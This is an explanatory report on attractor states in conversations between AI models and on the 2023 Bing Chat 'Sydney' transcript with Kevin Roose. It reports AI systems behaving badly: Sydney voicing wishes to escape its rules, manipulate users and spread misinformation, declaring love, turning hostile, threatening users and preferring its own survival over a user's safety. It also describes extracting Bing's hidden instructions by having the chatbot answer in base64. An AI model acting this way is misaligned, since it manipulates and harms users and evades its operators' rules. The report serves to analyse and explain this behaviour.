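Opus 4 also reached the blissful state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of interactions in automated safety tests that gave it a task or a role. In one of these, an auditing model was trying to draw out dangerous behavior, and Opus 4 went from planning a criminal network to writing that "the gateless gate stands open."

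Anthropic ran the experiment on several generations of Claude for the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The opening instructions were variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context." The models differed in what they discussed and how their conversations ended.

| Model | Most common subject | A frequent ending |
|---|---|---|
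| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | "Spiritual bliss" (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The performative side of the exchange (46%) | Trading single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, often about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation and Opus 4.5 used 0.2. Since the models received the same kinds of instructions and no human took part, this difference must come largely from the models. Anthropic writes that the conversations reveal distinct "personalities", but that these may be no more than stylistic habits from training.

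### The same experiment with other models

Models from other companies settle into different patterns. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a 2026 post from a research training program, describes 30-turn conversations between copies of the same model, with many models each tested on five opening prompts. Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and keep refining them. When the experimenter asked them to talk about climbing, they offered each other tailored training plans, analyzed arguments about climbing grades and got stuck repeating "Grades are local."

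The experimenter then tried to block the pattern by instructing GPT-5.2 not to design systems, number its versions, write code or create decision trees, and to talk "like a person would". The conversation began with a reflection on why busy days can feel alike, but by turn 22 the copies had built a branching procedure in which the other speaker was to reply with two words and receive a ten-minute task. A behavior that returns despite instructions against it is much better evidence of a disposition than one that the context invites. However, when the experimenter combined the same ban with a request to discuss climbing, three conversations stayed on climbing, though in oddly technical detail. Evidently, preventing the pattern took both the ban and a definite subject.

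Not every model has a pattern of its own. Copies of OLMo, a model whose intermediate training stages are available, did not end their conversations in a consistent way. At one early stage of post-training, every conversation ended up repeating stock assistant phrases word for word. At a late stage of reinforcement learning, four of five became meditative, with lines such as "I listen. I wait." The finished model's conversations were mixed. With only five conversations per stage, the details may be due to chance, but the large changes between stages suggest that an ending can depend on post-training as well as on the human writing the base model learned from.

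Models other than Claude also reach bliss. For *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five conversations of 60 messages with each of seven models and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify the stages of each conversation. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself reached the spiritual stages in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

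The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's finding that the blissful ending disappeared entirely from the 4.5 generation onward. The results may differ because Anthropic looked for affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, while Lopez-Sola and colleagues also counted quieter meditative exchanges. They used a different opening prompt too, and their conversations may have run longer. Until someone applies both definitions to the same transcripts, it is unclear whether later Claude models lost the tendency or only its most flamboyant form.

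### Twenty topics and a separation score

The results of free conversation depend a lot on the opening prompt and on how the experimenter reads the transcripts. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ting-Wen Ko and Jonas Geiping instead assigned the models 20 topics, including the death penalty, school uniforms and Pokémon GO, and measured the results numerically. Two models discussed each topic for 20 turns, one instructed to support a position and the other to oppose it. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models. The study covered seven models, plus Claude 4.5 Opus in shorter conversations with itself.

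A program turned every reply into a vector of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar meanings lie close together. The researchers subtracted each topic's average vector so that debates about zoos and taxes would not differ simply because of their subjects. A model's endpoints are the vectors of its last replies. When copies of a model debated each other, the vectors of different models' replies started in the same region and moved apart.

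Ko and Geiping measured how far apart the models ended up by dividing the distance from each model's endpoints to those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints, both calculated as averages of squared distances. Every model scored above 1, which the researchers interpret as separation. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

A score above 1 shows very little, though, because the formula guarantees it. If *W* is the spread of a model's endpoints around their center and *d* is the distance between two models' centers, the score of model A with nearest neighbor B works out as

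score = 1 + W(B) / W(A) + d² / W(A)

Two models with identical endpoints would score 2. Only the last term measures how far apart the centers are. Gemini Flash's three terms are 1, 1.99 and 1.09, so about half of its score comes from having a neighbor whose answers vary more than its own. Nemotron's last term is only 0.31.

The study also has better evidence. A silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how much closer each endpoint is to its own group than to the nearest other group. Grouping the endpoints by model gave a score of 0.066, which is weak but far above what random labels produced. Grouping them by topic gave −0.032, but the researchers had already subtracted the topic averages, which made a low score likely. The models also separated when both speakers were neutral "discussants", so the assigned sides did not create the pattern. The endpoints fell in similar regions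 when the researchers repeated selected debates three times, and the broad pattern held when they used a different program to produce the vectors.

These regions are wide. For five of the eight models, the answers to different topics were further apart at the end of the debates than at the beginning, so those models did not converge on a single speech. A model does seem to have a recognizable way of continuing a debate. Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly discussed the debate itself, asking whether the two sides had really tested their agreement. A model that rated the transcripts classified about 7 percent of Haiku's argument as such commentary in the first three turns and 48 percent in the last three. Copies of GPT-4o mini praised each other's commitment, and Grok 4.1 kept disagreeing.

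Anthropic's open-ended experiment supports the finding about Claude Haiku 4.5, which again stood out for discussing the conversation itself. This was the main subject in half of its exchanges. Haiku did this both when it was assigned a topic and opposing sides and when it was assigned nothing, so a user's expectations can't explain the behavior.

### How two copies exaggerate a tendency

Even without a user, whoever wrote the opening prompt influences these conversations. Telling a model that it has complete freedom, for example, may suggest a story about what an AI would do with freedom. Each copy's habits also become part of the other's input. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that Claude has only a slight bias toward consciousness and bliss, which grows out of control when the model keeps building on its own output. He compares it to an image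 generator that repeatedly redraws its own picture until a barely visible bias becomes a caricature.

The same bias in a model can have very different effects depending on whom the model talks to. Suppose a model's replies are always 10 percent more mystical than the messages they answer. If two copies of the model talk to each other, the mysticism grows about 17-fold over 30 messages (1.1³⁰ ≈ 17). If the model instead talks to a person whose replies are always 20 percent less mystical than the messages they answer, each exchange multiplies the mysticism by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and only about 15 percent of it remains after 30 messages (0.88¹⁵ ≈ 0.15). The first conversation therefore shows the direction of the bias but exaggerates its size, and an ordinary user might never notice it.

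Some of the settling has little to do with any particular model. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) describes two different models that exchanged messages of up to 50 tokens, starting from a single sentence and without instructions. Many of the conversations became repetitive, and both models then kept the repetition going. Getting stuck is therefore weak evidence about a model, though where a conversation gets stuck is more informative if other models get stuck elsewhere.

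A conversation can reach a distinctive ending that the model would not have chosen. A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* points out that a person may eat every potato chip in a bowl even though, if they stopped to think, they would realize they were full. Similarly, each reply in a blissful exchange may just be a likely response to the one before. When Anthropic let the copies of Opus 4 end their conversations, the copies did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual phase. Discussing consciousness therefore looks like a fairly robust habit of Opus 4, while the bliss also required a conversation that neither copy could leave.

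Changing the model's conversation partner can remove most of the effect. In tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), a model based on Claude Opus 4 played users and other roles in 1,160 conversations with Opus 4.1, each 24 to 64 turns long. Spiritual declarations were rare in these conversations, whereas about a third of Opus 4.1's conversations with itself ended in bliss. Many of the tests involved extreme scenarios, such as a request for help acquiring nuclear weapons, so they don't show what happens when a sympathetic person asks the model about its inner life. Opus 4 showed no clear difference from Opus 4.1 in these tests, which suggests that the earlier figure of 13 percent also depended on the scenarios or on how Anthropic counted.

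Some habits persist when a model is given a different role. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes a conversation between two copies of Grok, one of which played an ordinary user who wanted help with a spreadsheet. Several turns later, both were writing in capitals about fantasy football and video-game bosses. Copies of Claude in the same arrangement drifted into a long, tender goodbye in which the supposed user closed the laptop. Grok's escalation and Claude's difficulty with endings had also appeared in their other conversations, on different subjects.

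For GPT-4o, the partner seems to have mattered more. When the commenter had it talk to a copy of itself, the result was pages of advice on involving parents and teachers in school technology projects. The same person also showed an exchange between GPT-4o and a mystical character called Fi. GPT-4o had no description of a character to play and could not see Fi's, but it answered in Fi's style, writing of stillness and of a sanctuary "witnessed into being". Although this is a single exchange chosen by one person, it shows how a partner can lead a model to produce prose that it apparently does not produce with its own copy, much as critics say explorers do.

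A conversation between copies also affects what the model writes afterward. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed finished conversations before survey questions about the nature of the world. The models then described the world as more alive, agreed more often that nature is conscious and favored mechanical explanations less. The opening prompt alone changed fewer of their answers. A person who joined after such a conversation and asked a neutral question would get an unusual answer without having steered the model, because the model's own earlier text would already have steered it.

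### How easily a partner moves a model

Debates between different models make it possible to measure a partner's influence directly. For each topic, Ko and Geiping took the endpoint *s*ᴀ that model A reached with its own copy, the endpoint *s*ʙ that model B reached with its own copy, and the endpoint *m* that A reached when it debated B. The pull on A is

pull = (m − sᴀ) · (sʙ − sᴀ) / ‖sʙ − sᴀ‖²

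A pull of 0 means A did not move toward B's usual endpoint, and a pull of 1 means it moved the full distance in that direction. A's dominance over B is the pull on B minus the pull on A. The table gives each model's average pull across its partners and Claude Haiku's dominance over that model.

| Model | Average pull toward partners | Claude Haiku's dominance over it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 | Not paired |
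| Nemotron | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.27 | – |

Haiku moved four of its five partners clearly more than they moved it. Its advantage over the fifth, Qwen, is too small to distinguish from zero, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.18. GPT-4.1 nano appears to be the most malleable, but it was in only one of the 17 pairings, against GPT-4o mini, another small OpenAI model. Its score may therefore reflect that pairing as much as the model itself.

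Part of the pull may also be an artifact. If a model's debate with its own copy happened to have an unusual outcome, a second debate would on average end closer to other models' endpoints, whoever the partner was. This shift would inflate the measured pull toward the partner, most of all for models whose answers vary a lot between attempts. Averaging many debates between copies on each topic would give a better baseline.

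A separate measure avoids this problem by comparing how far apart two models' final answers are with how far apart the models usually end up. On average, the final answers were 23.6 percent closer together than usual, so the models influenced each other but mostly remained distinct. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68 percent closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended about as far apart as usual.

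In the transcripts, models that debated Haiku devoted about 15 percentage points more of their argument to commentary on the conversation than when they debated copies of themselves. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two sides had tested their consensus or were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and soon joined in. But Gemini Flash Lite also influenced its own partners, which became more flattering. How easily a model is influenced can therefore depend on the behavior in question.

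On this evidence, how much a model's behavior depends on its conversation partner is itself a property of the model. Researchers can measure it by giving several models the same set of partners and recording how far each model departs from its usual behavior. A mystical conversation with a model that readily takes on any partner's style reveals little beyond that readiness. The same conversation is more surprising, and needs more explanation, when the model usually keeps its own style.

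The measurements so far cover a few models debating public policy with other models. Haiku resisted Nemotron on school uniforms, but it may not resist a person who spends days asking about its retirement. Finding out would require several people to talk with several models.

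## The New York Times conversation with Bing Chat in February 2023

The best-known report of strange chatbot behavior describes a single conversation. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot, Bing Chat, to its search engine, using technology from OpenAI, and let a limited group of people try it. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the New York Times, talked with it for two hours on the evening of February 14. The model wrote that it wanted to be alive, that he was manipulating it, that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) wrote that he had trouble sleeping afterward.

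Roose was not an explorer of language models, though he had tried about half a dozen chatbots and set out to test the limits of what Bing Chat could say. The Times published the transcript, so anyone can check whether he or Bing Chat raised each idea first. The transcript is complete except for three replies, which a safety filter apparently deleted as they appeared and which Roose summarized.

### From search assistant to shadow self

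Roose sent 61 messages. During the first 14, the model mostly behaved like a cheerful assistant. It refused to reveal its code name, and when Roose guessed "Sydney", it asked how he knew. It wrote that it felt good about its rules and did not wish to change any. When he asked what new ability it would like, it named seeing images and videos. When he asked what stressed it, it wrote that not much did, but then mentioned people who test, trick or manipulate it.

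In his fifteenth message, Roose brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a person that holds their darkest traits. He wrote that everyone has one and asked what the model's was like. The model summarized Jung from a web search and wrote that it didn't think it had anything to repress or hide. But in the next paragraph it wrote that maybe it did have a shadow self, which wanted to see images, wished it could change its rules, or felt sad or angry.

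Roose answered that he wasn't sure either, but could imagine such a self wanting to see images or change its rules, both of which the model had suggested in its previous reply. He asked it to tap into that feeling and be "as unfiltered as possible". The model agreed, with the caveat that "this is not the real me", and produced the passage that made the conversation famous. It wrote that it was tired of its rules and of the Bing team, and that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive, to escape the chatbox and to destroy whatever it liked.

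Roose told the model that he felt good about it, praised it for being honest and vulnerable, and asked it to stay in its shadow self a little longer. The model had labeled its shadow-self passage an experiment, but he responded to it as a disclosure. From then on, the context included his statement that the passage expressed the model's real feelings.

He then asked for a specific destructive act. The filter deleted the first answer, so he rephrased the question as a hypothetical and got a list that included deleting Bing's data, spreading misinformation and manipulating users. When he asked whether the shadow self wanted something darker, the model began to describe making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes, and the filter deleted that answer too.

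The table shows who first raised the main ideas in the conversation. Each reply has the number of the message it answers.

| Idea | Who raised it first | What the other side did with it |
|---|---|---|
| The name Sydney | Roose, message 3 | The model later offered it as a secret |
| Wanting to change its rules | Roose, message 7 | The model denied it, then suggested it after the question about Jung |
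| Seeing images and videos | The model, reply 8 | Roose offered it as something a shadow self might want |
| A dark, hidden self | Roose, message 15 | The model doubted that it had one, then wrote as one |
| Freedom, being alive, destroying things | The model, reply 16 | Roose praised the passage and asked for a destructive act |
| Wanting to be human | The model, reply 17 | Roose asked whether it would be happier as one |
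| Developers who fear betrayal | Roose, message 37 | The model repeated the idea and elaborated on it |
| Having a secret to tell | The model, reply 42 | Roose asked for one it had never told anyone |
| Romantic love for Roose | The model, reply 44 | Roose asked why |

Roose mostly supplied roles and openings, and the model supplied the content, much as in Claude Opus 4's paperclip confession. But the model also created an opening itself when it offered to tell Roose a secret before he asked for one.

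The clearest case of mirroring came when Roose asked about the people who had built the model. The model named Alice, Bob and Carol, stock names from computer science examples, with invented surnames and funny stories. Roose pointed out that the companies' websites didn't list them. The model then wrote that these were aliases and that its makers hid their real names from it. Its reply included a question about whether he thought that was fair. He wrote that it wasn't, because they wanted information from the model and "won't even tell you their real names", and asked how that felt. The model repeated his complaint almost word for word, with "you" changed to "me", and wrote that it felt bad. By the end of the reply, it had written that its makers were using it, lying to it and hurting it.

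This grievance was about people who almost certainly did not exist. The model made them up. When Roose expressed doubt, it added that they were secretive, and when he sympathized, it described the secrecy as hurtful. An excerpt containing only the last reply would look like a chatbot's complaint about its real developers.

### The refusal

After the second deletion, the model wrote that it felt uncomfortable and asked to change the subject, as it had done once before. Roose asked it "as a friend" to keep going, and it called him "pushy or manipulative". When he objected, it accused him of exploiting it and told him to go away. If the model had simply given Roose what he was steering toward, it would have kept describing destructive acts.

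Sycophancy is a poor explanation for these replies, since a sycophantic model would have accepted Roose's assurance that he only wanted to understand it. Their likely sources are in parts of the context that Roose did not write. Microsoft gave the model hidden instructions at the start of every conversation, and users had got it to reveal what appeared to be the text of those instructions. One rule covers users who try "to manipulate Sydney". That rule may have contributed to the accusation of manipulation, since the model had listed manipulation among its sources of stress long before Roose gave it a reason to.

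The filter may also have contributed. It had twice replaced the model's text with a statement that the model could not discuss the topic. If these statements became part of the context, the model was continuing a conversation in which it had already refused twice.

The model copied the form of Roose's sentences even when it refused his request. He wrote that he was wondering if it would be willing to stay a little longer, and it wrote that it was wondering if he would be willing to leave it alone. Repeated copying like this is good evidence that the model's style depended on Roose, but not that the model agreed with him.

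The hostility lasted for two replies. Roose apologized, saying it was his first time chatting with the model like this. The model apologized in nearly the same words and forgave him.

### The declaration of love

In the transcript, the model declared its love for Roose after a buildup of several turns, although he had not asked for love and wrote that the declaration came "out of nowhere". The model ended an answer about hacking by asking whether he believed, trusted and liked it. He replied that he trusted and liked it. The model called him one of its favorite users, wrote that he made it feel alive, and asked whether it could tell him a secret. Roose asked for something it had never told anyone. After a long preamble, which he encouraged, it wrote that it was really Sydney and was in love with him.

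The name Sydney, which is half of this secret, has an obvious source in the hidden instructions, which told the model not to disclose it. When Roose asked for a secret, the context already contained one. The reply even reuses phrases from the instructions, such as the requirement to be "entertaining" and "engaging". The instructions are not an obvious source for the other half, in which the model turned Roose's offers of friendship, trust and liking into romance.

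Roose then tried six times to change the subject. He asked about the model's new responsibilities, asked for a change of topic, and then asked about movies, science fiction, programming languages and a rake for his lawn. The first five replies all came back to love. The one about programming languages listed Python, C++ and Java, then added that the model did not know the language of love. When Roose wrote that he was happily married and had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner, the model replied that the dinner was boring.

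This persistence is the best evidence against the idea that Roose got what he wanted, but some of it may have been mechanical repetition. The model ended thirteen replies in a row, from the one about why it loved him to the one about programming languages, with the same three questions about whether he believed, trusted and liked it. Each repetition gave the model another example to continue. Roose also kept mentioning love, usually to reject it, and the word appeared in some form in eight of the thirteen messages that prompted these replies.

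The model stopped declaring its love when Roose asked it to switch back into search mode and help him with a rake. It wrote several paragraphs of ordinary advice about handles and tines. When he thanked it, the model asked if he wanted to talk about something else. He said he didn't, but had the feeling that it did, and the model declared its love again in its next reply. The practical request had a large effect, as it did with Qwen, which returned to its assistant character when asked how-to questions. But the earlier text was still in the model's context, and Roose's last message invited the model to resume.

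### Five explanations

Microsoft published its account, *The new Bing & Edge*, on the night of February 15. According to GeekWire, this was before Roose's column appeared, although Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had spoken to Roose that day. Microsoft wrote that the chatbot could become repetitive or answer in an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. It thought long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would not encounter it.

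Confusion about which question the model was answering fits the declarations of love well, because its replies about movies and programming read as though it were still answering earlier messages. Matching the user's tone fits the shadow self and the complaint about the developers' names. Neither explains why the model became angry at a user who remained polite. The threshold of 15 questions is also hard to assess from this conversation, because Roose introduced the shadow self in his fifteenth message, so any effect of the session's length would have coincided with any effect of the change of subject.

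Scott told Roose that the length and range of the conversation might have contributed to the chatbot's odd replies, and that the more a user teases a model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality. This fairly describes how one odd reply makes the next more likely. Scott also said he didn't know why the model had described dark desires or declared love for Roose.

*How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) compares the model to an improvising actor who accepts whatever a partner proposes and adds to it. In McGregor's account, Microsoft's instructions created a cheerful character, Sydney, and Roose made it "Sydney noir" by proposing a dark hidden self. The safety filter also contributed by inserting refusals that the model then treated as its own lines.

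Of the five explanations, McGregor's covers the largest part of the transcript, including the refusal. But McGregor writes that every response can be explained by the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human writing online. An explanation this flexible would have fit just as well if the model had dismissed the question about Jung with a joke or said it hated Roose. McGregor explains the declaration of love by saying that such conversations are common online and that the earlier messages had primed the model to get stuck in one. That may be true, but many kinds of conversation are common online, and the explanation doesn't predict that the model would get stuck in this kind.

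Mike Solana, writing for Pirate Wires, was much harsher. He accused Roose of "making scary faces in a mirror" and then reporting what he saw. Solana pointed to the echo about the developers' names and noted that the list of destructive acts, which included fake news and offensive messages, resembled journalists' worries about AI. His charge is largely fair for the first half of the conversation. He was also right that Roose's remark about developers who feared betrayal introduced a science fiction plot, which the model continued.

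The idea that the model mirrored Roose explains the second half of the conversation much less well. Solana wrote that Roose "somehow" triggered the exchange about love, and wondered whether it was a programmed response to users who seem depressed. He then suggested that the model was imitating similar conversations between people. If so, the model added something that was not in Roose's messages. It also contradicted Roose about his marriage, which mirroring would not explain.

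Roose was more cautious than his critics suggest. He acknowledged that he had pushed the model out of its comfort zone and that most people would not spend two hours asking a search engine existential questions. He thought the model might have drawn on fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his questions about dark fantasies may have made unhinged replies more likely. Both explanations could be true. However, his column leaves out what led to the model's declaration of love. Roose wrote that the model said it wanted to tell him a secret, but not that he had just told the model he liked it and then asked for a secret it had never told anyone.

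### Other users' reports

We can't tell from one conversation whether the hostility or the love depended on Roose. Many other people who used Bing Chat in the same weeks posted screenshots. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected hostile examples in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). In one, a user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing nearby. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus and told the user they had "not been a good user". After another user pointed out that outsiders could override its instructions, the chatbot began calling that user its enemy.

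Hubinger could not be certain that every screenshot was real, but the examples shared traits, such as heavy repetition, that he thought a person would find hard to fake. He was surprised by how poorly Microsoft and OpenAI had trained the model, since many of its failures seemed new or worse compared with ChatGPT. That comparison is informative because ChatGPT was also available to people who enjoyed provoking chatbots. But a collection of bad examples leaves out the conversations in which nothing went wrong, so it can't show how common the hostility was.

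Some of these users had done things that would give a person reason to be hostile. Marvin von Hagen, an engineering student, had published the model's hidden rules on Twitter before he asked for its opinion of him. It called him a threat and wrote that its rules mattered more than not harming him. It also wrote that it would probably choose its own survival over his, according to Tangermann's *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) reports that the writer Ben Thompson got the model to vow revenge on a German student who had uncovered its instructions, and that it then called Thompson a bad researcher.

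Bing Chat could search the web, so the February reports are less independent of each other than they look. Once articles about its misbehavior existed, they could enter the context of new conversations. When the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien was testing the chatbot, it began complaining about past news coverage, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*. A model that has just retrieved stories about a menacing chatbot called Sydney could continue that character, even if the user is friendly.

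An exchange from November 2022 avoids this problem. On November 23, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) recounts that the chatbot became rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "alone and powerless". *20th February 2023* (Willison, 2023) points out that this was a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was also more than two months before the publicity about Bing, so neither Gupta nor the model could have been imitating those stories.

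Mollman could not confirm that the earlier replies were authentic, but their style closely matches that of the February screenshots. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* says another forum user wanted the bot "removed or fixed completely". Gupta had also provoked the bot. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes Gupta's messages becoming more aggressive as the conversation went on, with swearing and threats of exposure.

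Gupta and Roose may also have been talking to different models. Microsoft said that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature that it had begun testing in India in late 2020, using earlier models. If the underlying model had changed by February, the common cause of the hostility may have been Microsoft's instructions or the conversations it used for training. In that case, OpenAI's model might not have shown the same hostility on its own.

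Another user evidently got one of the most quoted themes of Roose's conversation, the chatbot's wish to be human, through a confrontation and without inviting it to play a dark character. Jacob Roach, a writer for Digital Trends, opened his conversation by asking whether a Reddit screenshot of the chatbot losing its mind was real, according to BGR's *Bing AI Says It Wants To Be Human*. He later told the chatbot that he would publish one of its answers. In his account, quoted in The Post Millennial's *Bing's ChatGPT says 'I want to be human'*, it begged him not to, because readers would think it was not human. When he asked whether it was human, it said that it was not but wanted to be.

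### The turn limits

Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot. According to the forum post *Redditors' reactions to the Bing chatbot was ... interesting*, the limits announced on February 17 were 5 turns per session and 50 per day. Roose asked to see the model's rules in his fifth message, so the session limit would have ended his conversation ten messages before he mentioned Jung.

If reports of strange replies became rarer afterward, that would support Microsoft's explanation only weakly. Mollman reports that by February 24 the chatbot was also declining to continue when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Microsoft had therefore limited both the length of conversations and their subjects, and either change could explain a drop in strange replies. A turn limit may also hide a disposition without removing it.

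### Why nobody can rerun the conversation

In February 2023, someone with the right access could have returned to Roose's request for a secret and generated the next reply fifty times, to see whether the declaration of love was likely by that point or a fluke. They could also have removed Roose's praise or the model's earlier emotional replies to see what difference they made.

That model is no longer available. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, write that Microsoft changed Bing within weeks so that users could no longer bring up the Sydney character. They add that OpenAI probably never offered the same versions of the model to developers. Giving the original hidden instructions to the remaining versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 does not recreate the character.

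Another problem with newer models is that their training text includes material about Sydney, such as Roose's article, Gupta's complaint and Hubinger's examples. Milička and Bednářová had 12 models write fables under several instructions, one of which was "You are Sydney". With that instruction, Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced the runs of short, parallel sentences the original was known for. If a current model received Roose's messages and declared its love, it might only be continuing a famous story. A model trained only on text from before February 2023 would avoid this problem, but it could show only whether some other model would respond in the same way.

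Milička and Bednářová also think that a badly chosen sampling method, the procedure for picking each token, probably caused the original's repetitiveness. If they are right, some of the persistence that unsettled Roose came from a software setting.

### A verdict on each behavior

Roose's steering explains most of the shadow-self passage. He supplied the dark character and asked the model to speak for it without a filter, and the model introduced the resulting speech as an experiment. The model supplied the details, but AIs that long to be free and alive are so common in fiction that many models could have written the same speech on request. On the graded scale, the passage belongs under specific steering, perhaps in the lowest grade. Still, the model took up the role after little encouragement, despite instructions to be positive and avoid controversy. The wish to be human also appeared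 in Roach's conversation, without the shadow self, which is a reason to judge it separately.

The hostility is much better evidence of a disposition. Several people reported it independently, one of them before there was any publicity to imitate, and it contradicted how Microsoft had told the model to behave. Some of them provoked it, but that is a weak objection, because the model may have been disposed to turn hostile when a user criticized it, corrected it, threatened to expose it or kept pressing after it had refused. Many people do such things to a search engine that gives a wrong answer. The two hostile replies Roose received fit this pattern, though they were mild by comparison. How often the model turned hostile is unknown, as is how much the hidden instructions contributed.

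The declaration of love is the hardest to judge. Roose gave the model an opening by saying he trusted and liked it and then asking for a secret, but the model introduced the romance, and he spent much of the next hour trying to get away from it. A tendency to follow the user's expectations therefore explains the declaration poorly. The model may instead have been disposed to make such declarations, but the evidence for that comes largely from this one conversation. Nathan Edwards, an editor at The Verge, did report that Bing claimed to have fallen in love with one of its developers, so the theme was not unique to Roose. But Microsoft had testers in more than 169 countries, so even a very rare reply would probably have reached someone, and once it was in the context, the model's tendency to repeat itself could have kept it going.

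## What experienced explorers say their skill is

Roose got Bing Chat's strangest replies in two hours, without any special experience. Explorers think their hundreds of hours with models have taught them something more. Cube Flipper (2026), in *A Conversation with Anima Labs*, gives a sympathetic outsider's account of how explorers work. They take what models write about themselves seriously and interpret it directly, whereas academic researchers tend to discount it. Cube Flipper asks readers to imagine psychologists limited to questionnaires and double-blind tests, and thinks that without explorers nobody would have noticed Claude 3 Opus's unusual personality.

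The claim of skill combines at least four abilities:

- producing behavior that other users can't
- noticing small signs in a model's text
- knowing which behavior is typical of which model
- getting better work from a model by handling it well

Someone could have any of these skills without the others. The first is weak evidence that a behavior comes from the model, because a person who is very good at steering would have it too. Noticing signs and knowing what is typical matter more, since they would help an explorer tell a model's habits from the effects of the conversation.

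### Producing what others cannot

Janus describes some techniques in forum posts collected as *All of janus's Comments + Replies*. Since a base model only continues text, Janus has to control what happens next by changing something inside the story that the characters could come across. Someone who wants a mathematical proof, for example, might write the opening of a textbook chapter. According to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an introduction to Janus's collected writings, the simulator view helped Janus develop a repertoire of such techniques.

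Some of the advice is simple enough for anyone to try. When a LessWrong user doubted that models could make original jokes, Janus guessed that the user had asked for one directly and suggested starting a silly conversation instead. In that conversation, though, the user's own jokes become part of the context.

Janus also seems to have extracted a sample conversation from Bing Chat's hidden instructions. At first the chatbot would only summarize it, and Janus planned to try again the next day in case the summary was invented. On the second attempt, Janus got the exact wording by having the chatbot write in base64, a way of encoding text, because markers in the plain version seemed to cut the message short. This is a good demonstration of skill because other people can check it. If the text was really in the instructions, separate attempts should produce the same words.

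Other techniques are harder to distinguish from steering. In Cube Flipper's account, antra suggests that people can cultivate a model's self-awareness by responding to signs of it and mirroring them back. This may well work, but it would also appear to work if the model were only developing a character the user had shown interest in.

### Noticing signs and knowing a model's habits

After first using GPT-4's base model, Janus wrote that it was more sensitive to small changes in the prompt than earlier base models and harder to redirect. Once it had inferred something from the text, adding a sentence that contradicted the inference often didn't change how it continued. Janus sometimes couldn't get outcomes that seemed within reach. This observation is more useful than another eloquent transcript because a model that resists the prompter in this way isn't mirroring them. Researchers could test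 it by adding the same contradictory sentence to prompts for GPT-4's base model and an earlier one, then comparing how much the continuations change.

Janus did provide numbers for "truesight", the explorers' word for a model's ability to infer a great deal about an author from a short text. When the researcher Beth Barnes asked about two anecdotes whose records might be lost, Janus instead gave the GPT-4 base model two forum comments and, for each, measured the probability it assigned to the author's name. The probability was 92 percent for Gwern's comment and 6 percent for Barnes's. Janus offered to share the code and prompts.

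Other people quickly tried it, and one user got Gwern's name from the public GPT-4 in ten out of ten attempts. Megan Kinniment got it from ChatGPT with her third prompt, after Janus's own wording and a more leading question had failed. Jacob Pfau pointed out that Gwern was an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on the site. In Pfau's own earlier test, GPT-3 had correctly identified who wrote tweets about 10 percent of the time, after a rough correction for tweets that gave the writer away. He still considered this strong evidence of the ability.

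So Janus had noticed a real effect but illustrated it with an unusually favorable example. After Janus described the effect, other people found it in ordinary chat models within a few minutes. This supports the claim that explorers notice effects early, but not the claim that only explorers can produce them.

Janus has also reported behavior without such a demonstration. In another exchange, apparently about base models writing as if they knew they were language models, Janus said that many users had noticed this and that students were working on measuring it. A reader replied that it would be more convincing if they could show it reproducibly and "without forcing".

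### The dispute on LessWrong

Explorers' judgment came under attack in a discussion on *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*. One participant, the LessWrong moderator Raemon, had once rejected a comment submitted by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Janus was running as an agent. The comment described experiments on "base model mode", in which a chat model goes back to writing like a base model. Janus vouched for its factual claims and wrote that its findings were probably new. Raemon thought it looked like the reports of models exploring their own consciousness that the site rejects about 20 times a day. He guessed that he was missing something in it, but also that talking to AIs had warped Janus's judgment.

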